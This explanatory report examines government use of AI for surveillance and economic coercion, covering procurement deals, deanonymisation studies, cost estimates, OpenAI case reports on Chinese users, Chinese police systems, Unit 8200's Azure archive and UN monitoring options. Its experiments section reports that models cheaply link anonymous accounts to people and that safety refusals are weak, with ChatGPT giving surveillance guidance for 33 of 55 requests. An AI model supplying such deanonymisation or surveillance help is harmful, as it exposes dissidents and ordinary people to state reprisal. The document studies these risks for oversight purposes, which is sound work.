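# Government misuse of AI for surveillance and economic dominance, and proposals for UN-led monitoring

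## How governments get access to AI, and what international monitoring can mean

General-purpose AI is software that can do many kinds of task, such as translating, summarising documents, writing code or operating a computer, whereas older systems each did one job. Large language models such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini are the best-known kind. Governments use them for office work, and some also use them for military work. Two other uses have become internationally disputed. Governments can use AI to watch a population at much lower cost than before, and a government that controls the supply of chips or models can put pressure on countries that need them. Several proposals would have the United Nations, or a new agency connected with it, monitor advanced AI. They differ widely in what the monitor could see and whose consent it would need.

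The way AI models are built and run helps explain why outsiders have trouble seeing how governments use them. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the evidence by an international group of experts, describes how developers train a model on very large amounts of text, images or other data. In its account, the data passes through a network of simple connected units, and a training program adjusts the strength of each connection until the outputs improve. Those strengths are the model's weights. Anyone with the weights and enough computing power ("compute") can run the model. So what an outsider can learn about a government's use of AI depends mostly on who holds the weights and whose machines do the computing.

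### Four routes to a model

The simplest way for a government to get access to AI is to buy it. In the United States, the General Services Administration (GSA) negotiates purchases for the whole federal government. Its *Buy SI* page offers Google's Gemini at 47 cents per agency and xAI's Grok at 42 cents, both for a limited period, with 40% off usage charges for Claude and 50% off those for ChatGPT. When GSA announced the ChatGPT discount, which it expected to take effect on 1 October 2026, it said its AI agreements reached roughly 3.5 million federal employees. *Pentagon reaches agreements with 7 leading AI companies* (2026), a Reuters report in The Straits Times, describes deals to put commercial AI on the Defense Department's classified networks and says that over 1.3 million of the department's personnel had already used its main AI platform.

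A provider that runs the model in its own data centre is well placed to notice misuse because every request passes through its machines. It can log and filter requests, refuse some of them and close accounts. How much of this control it keeps when it sells to a government depends on the contract, but the public sees only a price list and a press release. OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* (the Defense Department's other name) claims that the company supplies its models only through the cloud, keeps its own safety systems running and has security-cleared staff in the loop, though this is the company's description of its own deal. Other contract terms can limit what a provider can monitor. A GSA draft clause from early 2026 would put broad prohibitions on what a contractor may do with government data, and a legal commentary, *GSA Delays Rollout of AI Procurement Terms and Conditions*,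 notes that "government data" includes both what officials type in and what the system returns.

A state can also compel a company under its jurisdiction to supply a service or hand over records. A milder form of pressure is to make government business depend on terms that the company would otherwise reject. The company can still refuse, but it loses the business. The same GSA draft is an example. According to the law firm Gibson Dunn's *GSA AI Procurement Rules Would Introduce New Disclosure and Use-Rights Requirements* (2026), it would require companies to grant the government an irrevocable licence for "any lawful" use. Baker Botts' *GSA’s New AI Clause* interprets the clause as overriding a provider's terms of service and stopping a system from refusing work because of the provider's own discretionary policies. GSA later softened the text. According to Crowell & Moring's *GSA Issues Proposed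 AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback*, the revised version lets the company keep ownership of its underlying model and narrows the government's licence, though this too was only a proposal.

When a government compels a provider to supply AI, the provider may still see as much of how it is used as it would under an ordinary sale, but it loses the freedom to act on what it sees. If the order also requires secrecy, outsiders may never learn that the arrangement exists.

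A government can download an open-weight model, meaning one whose developer has published the weights, without any provider's agreement. Bengio and colleagues note that the developer cannot recall such a model, and that users can strip out its safeguards more easily and run it outside any monitored environment. The developer might know that somebody downloaded the model but will not know that a security service is using it to sort through intercepted email.

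Finally, a state can build its own model. This is expensive, at least for frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models of the day. Bengio and colleagues put the cost of developing a leading system from scratch at hundreds of millions of US dollars, and the necessary compute is overwhelmingly in the United States and China. A state that builds its own model has no outside provider to refuse it or report on it. Outsiders can still see physical signs such as a large data centre, orders for chips and a heavy draw on the electricity grid. They can infer from these that the state is computing on a large scale, but they can learn very little about its purpose.

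Most countries will build little at this level. UN India's *AI explained*, a summary of a report by UN-appointed scientists, notes that many developing countries depend on AI they cannot build, inspect or audit. A ministry in such a country may be able to use a foreign model to watch its citizens but have no way to check what the supplier can see.

### Surveillance in four steps

Surveillance can be divided into four steps, which general-purpose AI does not affect equally. A government first *collects* data, such as camera footage, phone records, border files and social media posts. It then *links* the records that belong to one person, which can include tying an anonymous account to a real name (deanonymisation). Next, it *infers* something from the linked records, for instance that the person organised a strike or is a journalist's source. Finally, it *acts*, which can mean a police visit,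 a refused visa or worse.

Language models change the collection of surveillance data least, because collection still depends on tools such as cameras and cable taps. They may encourage more of it indirectly, since data that nobody had time to read was hardly worth gathering before and now might be. They have a greater effect on linking records about the same person. Conventional software matches records on fixed fields such as a phone number or date of birth, but a language model can also compare free text for clues to identity, such as a turn of phrase or a mention of someone's home town.

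The largest change is probably to inference, because it used to require so much labour. If an agency holds a million intercepted messages and an analyst needs thirty seconds for each, reading them all would take more than 8,000 hours, or between four and five years of one person's working time. An agency without enough analysts had to choose whom to read about, which protected everyone else. Many copies of a language model can process the same messages in parallel, and the agency pays for computing time instead of salaries. Mass surveillance, the collection or analysis of data on a whole population or large group without individual suspicion, is therefore more practical for text than it used to be.

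Inferences that AI makes at low cost can still be wrong. Bengio and colleagues report that current systems still fabricate information, and even a small error rate matters when a system screens many people. Imagine a system that screens ten million people for a thousand real suspects, catches 99% of them and wrongly flags 1% of everybody else. It will flag 990 suspects and about 100,000 people who have done nothing, so fewer than one flag in a hundred is right. Whether those people are harmed depends on how the government acts on the flags. That step still needs police, courts and officials, and a government can automate it with or without a language model. Xiong (2026), in *Why the world needs the UN to keep an eye on AI*, cites predictive policing that disproportionately targets particular communities, and automated welfare systems that shut out vulnerable people.

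All of this describes what a model can do. Proving that a particular government has used one to link or infer information in this way requires different evidence.

### Economic coercion, competition and security controls

The second worry concerns relations between states. A state uses economic coercion when it imposes economic loss on another state, or threatens to, so that the other will change its policy. A country may dominate the market for AI chips or models without doing this.

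The most careful legal definition of coercion to hand is in the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2023/2675* (2023), which lets the EU respond when a non-member country puts pressure on it. Under Article 2, coercion exists where a country applies or threatens a measure affecting trade or investment in order to prevent or obtain a particular act by the EU or a member state, and so interferes in their "legitimate sovereign choices". The definition therefore requires a demand. If an American or Chinese company wins a market with a cheaper model, local firms lose money and a whole industry may disappear, but this is competition, because nobody has demanded a change of policy in return for ending the losses. The company's government would meet the definition if it then threatened to cut off the model unless the customer country dropped a tax.

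Security controls are harder to classify. A state that refuses to export advanced chips because a rival's army would use them is trying to deny a capability, and in the simplest case it asks for nothing in return. But the same restriction can also be used to press for concessions, and an offer to lift it in exchange for a trade concession would be good evidence of that. In such cases, the regulation requires the EU to weigh several factors rather than apply a bright-line rule: how severe and lasting the measure is, whether it belongs to a pattern of interference, how far it intrudes on sovereignty, whether the country imposing it has a legitimate concern that is internationally recognised (the preamble mentions peace and security, and human rights), and whether that country first made a serious attempt to settle the matter by negotiation or adjudication.

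Not all coercion in this sense is illegal. The regulation relies on a 1970 UN General Assembly declaration, under which no state may use economic measures to coerce another into subordinating its sovereign rights, and treats that rule as binding custom. But the European Union interprets the rule as prohibiting pressure only if it is serious enough and is meant to make the target do something that is within its sovereignty and that it has no legal duty to do. The regulation also leaves the judgement to the European Commission and the Council, so the target of the pressure decides whether it was coercion, and an exporting state could reasonably object to that.

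### What counts as misuse

A workable test is that a government misuses AI when its use breaks a law that binds it, violates human rights it must respect, or breaches a commitment to other states. Under this test, police misuse AI if they use it to search private messages without a warrant required by statute. A programme that national law permits is also misuse if it violates the right to privacy. Economic coercion is misuse if it breaks a trade agreement or is severe enough to be unlawful, but an export control is not misuse merely because it hurts another state's economy.

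A usage restriction is a limit that a provider sets on what customers may do with its model. Breaking one breaches a contract or the company's rules, but is not necessarily misuse in the sense above. A use that the provider allows can still violate human rights.

Governments dispute how any such test applies and who gets to apply it. The Decoder's *Pentagon pushes AI companies to deploy unrestricted models on classified military networks*, citing Reuters, reports that in early 2026 US military officials held that they should be free to use commercial AI in any way that complies with US law, without further rules from companies. Anthropic refused to let its model Claude be used for domestic surveillance or to control autonomous weapons. Even if the Pentagon is right that a company should not set the limits, it remains an open question whether national law is the only limit that counts. Xiong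 contrasts the EU's strict rules for high-risk applications with the American preference for voluntary standards and China's treatment of AI as a matter of state. A system that one government calls misuse may therefore be lawful in another country.

### What monitoring can mean

Monitoring, in the broad sense, means that a body outside the developer regularly collects information about AI development or use. In proposals for international oversight, the word covers at least four jobs, and a body that does one well may be unable to do the others.

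Scientific assessment is the form of monitoring that requires the least from states. Experts gather the available evidence and publish what it supports. Bengio and colleagues do this and make no policy recommendations. The UN now has its own body for this, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, whose role UN India describes as "scientific rather than regulatory". Assessors can establish that models have become good at identifying anonymous writers, but they have no means of finding out whether an interior ministry is using models to do so.

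Incident reporting collects accounts of particular events after they happen. It needs a witness who is able to notice the event and has a reason to report it, so how a government got its model matters a great deal. A provider that hosts the model might report abuse. If a security service runs an open-weight model on its own servers, the main witness is the service itself, and everyone else has to wait for a leak or for a victim to work out what happened.

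Verification is narrower and much more demanding. It checks whether a party keeps a specific commitment, using evidence that the other parties can trust. The standard comparison is the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), whose inspectors check that states do not divert nuclear material to weapons. Verification requires a promise precise enough to check and access to something that would look different if the promise were broken. A promise not to train a model above a certain size might meet both conditions, while a promise not to use AI to oppress people meets neither.

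Enforcement imposes a consequence for a breach, such as the loss of a supply, a sanction or a court order. A monitor can verify compliance without having the power to enforce it. It is often better for another body to handle enforcement, because states are more willing to admit inspectors who cannot punish them.

A UN body's powers to monitor AI would depend on the United Nations Charter. The General Assembly, where each member has one vote, can discuss almost anything, commission studies, set up subsidiary bodies and approve a budget that members must pay for, but on policy it can only make recommendations to states. It could create a panel of experts but could not oblige a government to open a data centre to them. The Security Council has much stronger formal powers. All UN members agree to carry out its decisions, it may investigate situations that could lead to international friction,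 and once it finds a threat to the peace it can order economic sanctions or authorise force. Such decisions need nine of its fifteen votes and no veto from China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom or the United States. An autonomous agency rests on its own treaty, which can provide for inspectors and binding rules, but it binds only the states that join, and only to what they accepted.

The Charter also bars the UN from intervening in matters "essentially within the domestic jurisdiction" of a state, except where the Council takes enforcement action. A government accused of spying on its own citizens may cite that clause. But members have also pledged in the Charter to promote respect for human rights, and many have signed treaties that spell out this duty, so it is hard to call the subject purely domestic. Xiong argues that the UN's influence has come more from symbolic authority than from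 enforcement, and gives the Universal Declaration of Human Rights of 1948 as an example of a text that changed what governments could plausibly justify. This may be true of the UN's effect on smaller powers over decades. But the two countries that hold most of the world's AI compute both have a veto, so they would have a binding duty to submit to a monitor only if they agreed to it.

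## Experiments on what language models add to surveillance

Researchers have directly tested inference and linking, two of the four steps of surveillance. Skilled investigators could always do both by hand, and since the 2000s computer scientists have been able to link records in orderly data such as film ratings. The experiments therefore matter mainly for what they show about cost and about the use of messy text that older programs could not handle.

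### Inferring traits from text

Staab, Vero and colleagues (2023), in *Beyond Memorization*, ran the first broad test of how well language models infer personal traits from text. They took 520 public Reddit profiles and worked out by hand what they could about eight traits: age, sex, education, occupation, relationship status, income, location and place of birth. Nine language models then read the comments and guessed the same traits. The best, OpenAI's GPT-4, matched the human label with its first guess 85.5% of the time and within three guesses 95.2% of the time. It did best on sex (97.8%) and worst on income (62.5%). Some of the clues were slight. In one illustration, a writer complains about waiting at a junction for a "hook turn", and GPT-4 places the writer in Melbourne, where drivers make that manoeuvre.

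The human labellers used as a baseline had the advantage of a search engine and could see which forum each comment came from. Two of them needed about 112 hours, which would cost roughly $2,250 at an assumed $20 an hour. GPT-4 took 27.5 minutes and cost about $20. After a commercial tool had removed place names and similar details, GPT-4 still identified the location correctly about 55% of the time, down from 86%.

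The 85.5% figure measures agreement with a careful reader, because the labels were the researchers' own judgements. The comments came from forums where people were likely to give away personal details. For both reasons, I would not read the figure as the chance that a model is right about a random internet user. GPT-4 is long out of date, and the result is best taken as a record of when it became possible to infer such details cheaply.

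### Linking accounts to people

Police who know that somebody is a middle-aged woman in Melbourne would still have to deanonymise her to learn who she is. Tests of deanonymisation measure *recall*, the share of findable people whom the system names correctly, and *precision*, the share of its answers that are right. A system can usually raise its precision by giving no answer when its confidence is low, but this lowers its recall.

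In *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs*, Lermen, Swanson and colleagues (2026) tested an agent, meaning a model that can search the web by itself, on 338 users of the technology forum Hacker News who had linked their accounts to their LinkedIn pages. The researchers removed names, links and other direct identifiers, then gave the agent a description of each user. It correctly identified 226 of them (67%), and 90% of the identifications it made were correct. The cost was $1 to $4 per profile. The researchers estimate that a human investigator could need hours for the same work, but they did not time one.

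A larger test had a proper baseline, adapted from a method that computer scientists used in 2008 to identify people from Netflix film ratings. The task was to match 987 LinkedIn profiles to the right accounts among about 89,000 on Hacker News. At 99% precision, the baseline found 0.1% of the accounts and the language models found 45.1% (the paper's separate analysis of pool size gives 33.0% for what looks like the same setting). Most of the gain came from having a model reason about a shortlist of candidates, since recall without that step was only 4.4%.

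Recall depends heavily on how much a person has written. When Lermen and colleagues split the activity of 9,781 Reddit users who discussed films into two halves and tried to match them, recall at 90% precision was 8.5%. Recall was 3.1% for users who had mentioned a single film in both halves and 48.1% for those who had mentioned ten or more.

The older method was at a disadvantage in these tests because it was designed for neat tables of ratings. *From Weak Cues to Real Identities* (Ko, Jeong and colleagues, 2026) compares it with language models on that kind of data. Given eight slightly inaccurate film ratings and a pool of 1,000 Netflix users, OpenAI's GPT-5 picked the right user 99.0% of the time, and the older method did so over 98% of the time. With only two ratings, GPT-5 was right 79.2% of the time and the older method 56% to 60%, while Anthropic's Claude 4.5 did no better than the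 older method. So language models seem to add little when records are orderly and plentiful, and more when records are sparse. The models can also work with data that isn't in a table. Ko and colleagues gave an agent 40 search histories from a set that the internet company AOL released in 2006, choosing ones that kept returning to the same places, jobs or interests. The agent named 10 people whose identities the researchers could corroborate from public sources.

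*AgentDoxx* (Wen and Li, 2026) is the newest benchmark with known answers. It tested 15 configurations of current models on 822 synthetic interviews about work, each based on public facts about a real person. The best five configurations, two of which used open-weight models, named the right person in 47% to 48% of cases. The models' confidence ratings were also fairly reliable for filtering out weak guesses. Keeping only high-confidence answers raised the precision of the six strongest configurations from 18–45% to 89–97%. In a baseline test without web search, three open-weight models still named 15% to 28% of the people from what they had learned in training. The risk varied widely by profession, with average recall of 51% for professors, whose work is publicly indexed, and 6% for actors.

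Chatbot conversations are harder to link because they are short. *Can Prompt Anonymity Protect Your Identity From LLM Providers?* (Pham, Sheils and colleagues, 2026) tested whether anonymous conversations could be matched to users whose earlier conversations were known. The system correctly matched at least one conversation for 50% to 75% of a group of about 30 programmers, but for at most about 10% of users in a much larger general group. In both cases, it also wrongly matched up to one in ten people who were not in its records, an error rate that may be too high for investigators.

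Models can refuse such requests, but refusals have not been much of an obstacle. Staab and colleagues saw refusal rates between zero and 10.7%, depending on the provider, and *ChatGPT as a Surveillance Assistant?* (2026) reports that ChatGPT gave practical surveillance guidance in response to 33 of 55 direct requests. Wen and Li found that an instruction to protect privacy cut average accuracy from 75.1% to 21.6% on a sample of interviews. However, in 37% of the answers that withheld a name, the model had already come across it while searching, and a security service running its own copy of a model would write its own instructions. Lermen and colleagues doubt that providers could reliably block the work, because each part of it resembles ordinary summarising or searching.

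### What the reading would cost

Providers charge by the token, a fragment of text that averages about three quarters of an English word. Suppose a state collects 10,000 tokens a day from each of a million people. That is about 7,500 words per person, which is more than most people write, so it can include text they receive. At $2 per million tokens, the state would pay $20,000 a day for the total of 10 billion tokens, or two cents per person.

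Two dollars per million tokens is a reasonable middle figure. *Retrieval-Augmented LLMs for Security Incident Analysis* (2026) collected list prices from early 2026, and *Why is AI-generated language so hard to understand?* (2026) gives an autumn price for GPT-5.6 Luna, a cheaper OpenAI model, apparently in the same unit. Output tokens cost more than input tokens, so the daily bills below also include a 200-token note on each person.

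| Model | Reading, $ per million tokens | Writing, $ per million tokens | Daily bill for a million people |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 0.22 | 1.32 | about $2,500 |
| DeepSeek V3 | 0.28 | 0.42 | about $2,900 |
| GPT-5.2 | 1.75 | 14.00 | about $20,300 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 3.00 | 15.00 | about $33,000 |

Actual bills can be lower still. In *SCARVA* (2026), a study of software security, a typical task with GPT-5.6 Luna used 1.8 million tokens and cost nine cents at November 2026 list prices. That is about five cents per million tokens, presumably because providers discount text that a model reads repeatedly. In the same study, the more expensive GPT-5.6 Sol, at $3.95 a task, was less accurate than Luna when neither had a second model checking its work.

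If human analysts did the same reading at 250 words a minute, each monitored person's 7,500 words would take half an hour, and a million people's text would take 500,000 hours every day. That would require 62,500 analysts working eight hours a day, with no days off. At $20 an hour, they would cost $10 million a day, 500 times the model's $20,000 bill. Staab and colleagues measured a cost ratio nearer 100, but they were paying 2023 prices for GPT-4.

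The $20,000 excludes the cost of collecting and storing the text, employing engineers, and checking the results. A security service may also be unwilling to send intercepted messages to a company's servers, and would then need its own chips and an open-weight model. Linking accounts to people costs more than reading text, but a medium-sized state could easily afford both. At Lermen and colleagues' $1 to $4 per profile, one attempt at identifying each of a million accounts would cost $1 million to $4 million, although cheaper models have probably brought this down. Kimi K3, one of the open-weight models that Wen and Li tested, used about 59,000 tokens per interview, which would cost 12 cents at $2 per million tokens, before any search fees.

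### The base-rate objection

Low-cost automated reading is of limited use if most of its flags are wrong. The screening system imagined earlier, which catches 99% of real targets and wrongly flags 1% of everyone else, does even worse in a larger population. With 1,000 targets among 100 million people, it would flag 990 targets and about one million other people, so only about one flag in a thousand would be right. If an analyst spent half an hour on each flag, reviewing them all would take 500,000 hours, or about 280 people working for a year. The assumed accuracy is also generous for a system that judges people's intentions from text.

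One reply is that a second review would cost little. If a second model with the same error rates were run on the million flagged people, and its mistakes were independent of the first model's, about 980 targets and 10,000 others would remain. A third pass would leave about 970 targets and 100 others, so most flags would be correct. After only two passes, human analysts could review the remaining cases in about 5,500 hours.

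I think this reply is half right. A second stage helps, and the confidence filter in Wen and Li's tests is evidence that models can discard many of their own bad guesses. But the two stages' mistakes will not be independent. The second stage may misclassify a novelist who writes about bombings, or a student who makes dark jokes, for the same reasons as the first. Sometimes the text itself is misleading. *Large language models can disambiguate opioid slang on social media* (2026), which used models to find posts on a rare topic, concludes that no text analysis can reliably tell whether an individual uses opioids, since anything people post may be untrue. Further passes over the same text cannot fix that, so the agency would need other evidence.

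Lermen and colleagues estimated that even if only one account in 10,000 had a match to find, their method would still find about 9% of the matches at 90% precision. To reach that precision, the system can make a false match for only about one in a million of the accounts that have no match. The test had about 5,000 such accounts, too few to measure a rate that low, so the result must come from a cut-off at which the sample happened to contain no false matches. Zero errors in 5,000 is statistically compatible with a true rate of up to about 3 in 5,000, and at that rate precision would be between 1% and 2%. The method may be good enough to answer the base-rate objection, but we would need a much larger test to know.

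Another reply to the base-rate objection is that a repressive state may not mind the errors. A court that requires evidence would throw out most of a million false flags, but an interior ministry that only wants to refuse passports or frighten people could act on all of them, and the fear of being wrongly flagged may itself keep people quiet. Police time is finite, though, and a state that punishes loyal citizens at random gives them less reason to be loyal. Still, the system's weakness at finding rare targets is not reassuring when the state acts on false flags, because the people wrongly flagged are the ones harmed.

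The objection is also weaker when the targets are common. If a government wants to find everyone who criticises it, and 5% of those 100 million people do, the same error rates give 4.95 million correct flags and 950,000 false ones, so 84% of the flags are correct. Mass screening is therefore much better suited to identifying critics than to catching terrorists.

### From the laboratory to an agency

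Experiments tend to test people who are easy to identify. Lermen and colleagues needed users whose identity they could confirm, which meant people who had not tried very hard to hide it, and they accept that their recall may be too high as a result. They argue that the rate of wrong guesses should be similar for other accounts, which is plausible but untested for people who deliberately mislead. When Wen and Li replaced some true details in a sample of interviews with false ones, average accuracy fell from 75.1% to 34.2%.

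Identification rates have been much lower on real anonymised data. Wen and Li also tested 1,250 real interviews that Anthropic had published with identifying details removed. They found 43 matches (3.4%) that held up over repeated runs, but had no way to confirm them. *A Critical Appraisal and Motivated Intruder Test of A Search Dataset* (2026) describes an attempt to identify people in search data anonymised for the EU's Digital Markets Act, with Alphabet, Google's parent company, judging the suspected matches. More automation raised the share of targets identified from 0.045% to 0.122%, but the share of suspected matches that were correct fell from 11.3% to 5.2%. The total work per correct match fell from more than five hours to about three, excluding Alphabet's checking. For now, I would give this result more weight than the benchmarks for well-anonymised data, but less for ordinary social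 media, where nobody has removed identifying details.

The experiments also cover a narrow range of material, mostly public writing by people who often discuss their work. *SPARC* (2026) notes that existing datasets for inferring personal traits consist of written social-media text and leave transcribed speech unexplored, though phone taps capture speech.

However, a security service may hold phone records, border files and identity registers, or buy commercial data as US agencies do, and any of these could settle a case that public text leaves open. It can also question a suspect or seize a phone. No experiment here gave a model such records, so the published recall figures could be too low for a well-equipped state and too high for a poorly equipped one. The figures also do not show whether any agency uses these methods routinely. Evidence of that has to come from documented deployments,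 such as those in China and Israel.

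## Commercial AI and cloud services in Chinese and Israeli surveillance

Public evidence about China comes mostly from OpenAI's records of ChatGPT use and from documents that Chinese agencies published themselves. For Israel, the main sources are leaked Microsoft documents and intelligence officers who talked to journalists. A company's records can show a user's prompts and the model's answers, but the company usually can't see what the user does afterward. A procurement notice shows what an agency wanted to buy, but the system may never have worked.

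### Requests to ChatGPT from China

OpenAI does not offer ChatGPT in China, but people there can reach it through a virtual private network, which hides a user's location. The company bans accounts that break its rules and publishes case studies about some of them. Four of its reports cover requests for surveillance help from accounts that seemed to be in China or to work for the Chinese authorities: *Operation “Peer Review”* (2025), *PRC-linked abuse* (2025), *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) and *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026).

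| Report | What users asked for | What ChatGPT supplied | Evidence of use |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, February 2025 | Sales pitches for a tool that monitors foreign social media, and repairs to its code | Both | Users claimed that findings had gone to Chinese embassies; unverified |
| OpenAI, October 2025 | Project plans and promotional material for a social media "probe" | Not stated, but it did no monitoring | Unverified |
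| OpenAI, October 2025 | A proposal for a system that warns of travel by "high-risk" Uyghur-related people | Not stated, but the user did not ask it to build the system | Unverified |
| OpenAI, February 2026 | A plan to discredit a Japanese politician, and edits to status reports on similar operations | It refused the plan and edited the reports | Some posts and websites matched the reports |
| OpenAI, June 2026 | A concept for a system that watches "key persons" online | About 500 words on storing and managing data, with nothing on how to collect it | None reported |

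In the Peer Review case, an operator used ChatGPT to debug code that appeared to run a surveillance tool. The operators described the tool as a program that would read posts on X, Facebook, Telegram and other platforms, look for calls to demonstrate about human rights in China, and pass what it found to the Chinese authorities. The code mostly relied on a different model, a small version of Meta's open-weight Llama 3.1, to read the posts. Ben Nimmo, an investigator at OpenAI, told the New York Times that the company had not uncovered such a tool before (Metz, 2025, *OpenAI Uncovers Evidence of A.I.-Powered Chinese Surveillance Tool*).

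The Uyghur proposal was to compare transport bookings with police records. Ordinary database software can do that if both sets of records contain a name or an identity number, so a language model may have contributed only the wording of the proposal. Other users wanted the model itself to investigate. One asked who was funding an X account that criticised the Chinese government, and another asked who had organised a petition in Mongolia. OpenAI says the model gave both users only public information, which did not include the answers.

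The February 2026 case has the most detail on activity outside ChatGPT. In October 2025, a user whom OpenAI linked to Chinese law enforcement asked for a plan to discredit Sanae Takaichi, who soon afterwards became Japan's prime minister. The model refused. About two weeks later, the same user asked it to polish a status report on what was clearly the same campaign, which had apparently gone ahead without ChatGPT. Other reports the user submitted claimed 300 people in one province worked on such operations. They also described using AI to monitor and profile targets, and listed two Chinese open-weight language models, DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen2.5, among the systems that teams had tried on their own machines.

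OpenAI could not confirm the claim about local models. It found a hashtag from the Takaichi report on several platforms, and a website that published personal information about dissidents under a name the user had mentioned. These matches make it more likely that the user was describing real operations, but they are evidence of harassment and propaganda. Only the user's account supports the claim that monitoring was behind them. The user had reason to impress superiors, although the reports described poor results. Of more than 50,000 posts on Western platforms, fewer than 150 drew over 300 shares or comments.

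OpenAI calls its October 2025 findings a limited snapshot, consistent with individuals using ChatGPT rather than large-scale adoption by an institution. The company has a commercial and political interest in the subject because it competes with Chinese developers and presents the bans as part of its case for "democratic AI". Outsiders cannot inspect the accounts, so they must rely on OpenAI's account of who the users were.

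### What Chinese agencies have disclosed

Chinese police forces and prisons have announced some of their uses of AI. Ryan, Allen and colleagues (2025) collected such announcements, along with procurement documents and job advertisements, in *The party's AI*. They work for the Australian Strategic Policy Institute (ASPI), a think tank that advises the Australian government, and the Human Rights Foundation paid for the research. Their interpretation is strongly critical of the Chinese Communist Party, but much of the evidence is in the Chinese authorities' own words.

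Most established surveillance in China uses computer vision, the branch of AI that recognises faces and objects in images. In 2020, a police newspaper reported that a system in Hangzhou had recognised a fugitive in the street and that officers had arrested him within 17 minutes. Language models were added later. Hangzhou announced in February 2025 that the "City Brain", its platform for combining citywide data, had integrated DeepSeek-R1 to help process data. Police in Weiyuan County, Gansu province, wrote the same month that their own DeepSeek-based platform could analyse suspects' movements and vehicles to help deploy officers.

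Prisons have described more intrusive plans. In March 2025 the prison administration of Fujian province said it was using DeepSeek to build a "knowledge graph" of inmates from their communication records, family backgrounds and risk assessments. It said the data could be used to predict trends and provide "precise management and control". A compulsory drug rehabilitation centre in Wuhan said its platform combined files, conversation records and behavioural data to warn staff of abnormal emotions. In both cases, a model would draw inferences that detainees have little chance to challenge.

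An agency's statement that it has deployed a system is stronger evidence than a supplier's brochure, but it can still mislead. A police bureau that has "integrated" DeepSeek may be using it to search millions of records, or may have given a few officers a chatbot for drafting reports. Local officials also have a reason to exaggerate, because the national "AI+" programme encourages them to adopt the technology. Ryan and colleagues judge that the city systems are still at a relatively early stage of using generative AI. Shanghai's Pudong district, whose platform reportedly had access to at least 290,000 cameras in 2021, had not announced how it used language models.

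AI is more firmly established in online censorship. Chinese law makes internet companies police their own users, and Tencent, Baidu and ByteDance sell AI censorship tools to smaller firms. At Baidu, software sorts posts into high-risk and standard queues, and people then judge satire, coded speech and other difficult cases. This two-stage arrangement, which could also reduce the false alarms discussed in the previous section, still needs many workers. ASPI examined 100 job advertisements from 2025 and found that they most commonly offered reviewers 3,000 to 6,000 yuan a month (about $420 to $840). Reviewers also report the software's mistakes so that engineers can correct them.

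Minority languages have been hard for software to read. DeepSeek and most other commercial models handle Uyghur, Tibetan, Mongolian and Korean poorly, according to Ryan and colleagues, because companies have little to gain from such small markets. To close the gap, the state is funding a laboratory that the Ministry of Education set up at Minzu University of China in 2023 to develop models in all four languages. The laboratory aims to build a "public-opinion prevention and control platform" that would track topics, analyse sentiment and give early warnings. Its research also covers countries in China's Belt and Road infrastructure programme. The laboratory's website is good evidence of the platform's purpose, but not of its use by any police force.

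The laboratory justifies this work as a defence of "national stability and ethnic unity" against people who spread false information online. A 2022 white paper by the Chinese Association for Artificial Intelligence cites counterterrorism and stability as reasons to analyse public opinion in neighbouring countries. Officials in Pudong stress preventing problems, and a procurement document for one of the district's towns promises a "contactless, and kind" form of law enforcement. The official aims for the courts are speed and fairness, and the Supreme People's Court has said that AI will assist judges but never make rulings.

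Some of these aims are ordinary. Brazil, for example, also uses AI to deal with a backlog of court cases. But Chinese rules define threats broadly. They require AI providers to restrict content that "subverts state power" or "harms the national image", so a system that works as officials intend can treat peaceful criticism as a danger. A use that national law permits can still violate human rights.

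### Whether surveillance reduces protest

None of these documents shows whether the technology helps a government stay in control, but economists have studied this question for face recognition. In *AI-tocracy* (2023), Martin Beraja, Andrew Kao, David Yang and Noam Yuchtman combined records of Chinese government contracts with a database of protests and other unrest compiled from news reports. They found that local governments bought more face-recognition AI after unrest in their area.

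It is harder to find out whether the purchases then reduced unrest, because officials often buy most where they expect trouble. To address this, the economists used the weather, which affects how likely people are to protest but which the police cannot influence. In areas that had already bought more of the technology, weather that favours protest led to less unrest than it did elsewhere. They therefore estimated how much the purchases weaken the link between weather and protest, which cannot be converted directly into a number of protests prevented.

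The study also found that companies with these contracts later produced more software for both government and commercial customers, and became more likely to export. If this is right, political control and a competitive AI industry can support each other, and repression need not hold back innovation.

The measure of unrest depends on news coverage, so if areas that buy more surveillance technology also suppress more news, some of the apparent fall in protest could be a fall in reporting. The findings also may not apply to language models. A camera can identify someone who has already joined a crowd, whereas a language model might identify the organisers from their messages before a protest, or might mostly produce false alarms.

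### Palestinian phone calls on Microsoft's cloud

Unit 8200, the Israeli military intelligence agency that intercepts communications, used Microsoft's Azure cloud service to store phone calls made by Palestinians in Gaza and the West Bank. The Guardian, the Israeli-Palestinian publication +972 Magazine and the Hebrew outlet Local Call revealed this in August 2025, drawing on leaked Microsoft documents and interviews with 11 people from the company and Israeli intelligence (+972 Magazine, *Microsoft storing Israeli intelligence trove used to attack Palestinians*).

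Unit 8200 had previously stored calls from tens of thousands of people it considered suspects. In late 2021 its commander, Yossi Sariel, met Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella. Engineers from both organisations then designed a separate area within Azure for the unit. Israeli sources described the aim as storing "a million calls an hour". By July 2025 Microsoft's servers in the Netherlands held 11,500 terabytes of Israeli military data, equivalent to about 200 million hours of audio, though the documents do not show how much belonged to Unit 8200. International Business Times UK's *Microsoft Cloud Used by Israel's Unit 8200 for Palestinian Surveillance* adds that the unit typically kept recordings for about a month, or longer if it needed them.

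This is clear evidence of mass collection, since the unit no longer needed to suspect people before storing their calls. One person working 2,000 hours a year would need 100,000 years to listen to 200 million hours of audio, so analysts must either choose a few people to listen to or use software to transcribe and search the recordings. In March 2025 the same three outlets reported that Unit 8200 was training a language model on intercepted Arabic conversations, so that officers could ask it questions about the people the unit monitors. It was unclear whether the unit had started using the model. The reporting on Azure does not link that model to Microsoft's servers.

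Three intelligence sources told the journalists that the unit had used the archive to plan lethal airstrikes in Gaza, and that the archive was often a basis for arrests in the West Bank. An officer who had served there said that when the army wanted to arrest someone but lacked a good enough reason, it looked in the archive for an excuse. The base-rate objection from the previous section hardly applies here, because the army has already chosen its target and only has to find something incriminating in a large store of private conversations, which it can probably do for almost anyone.

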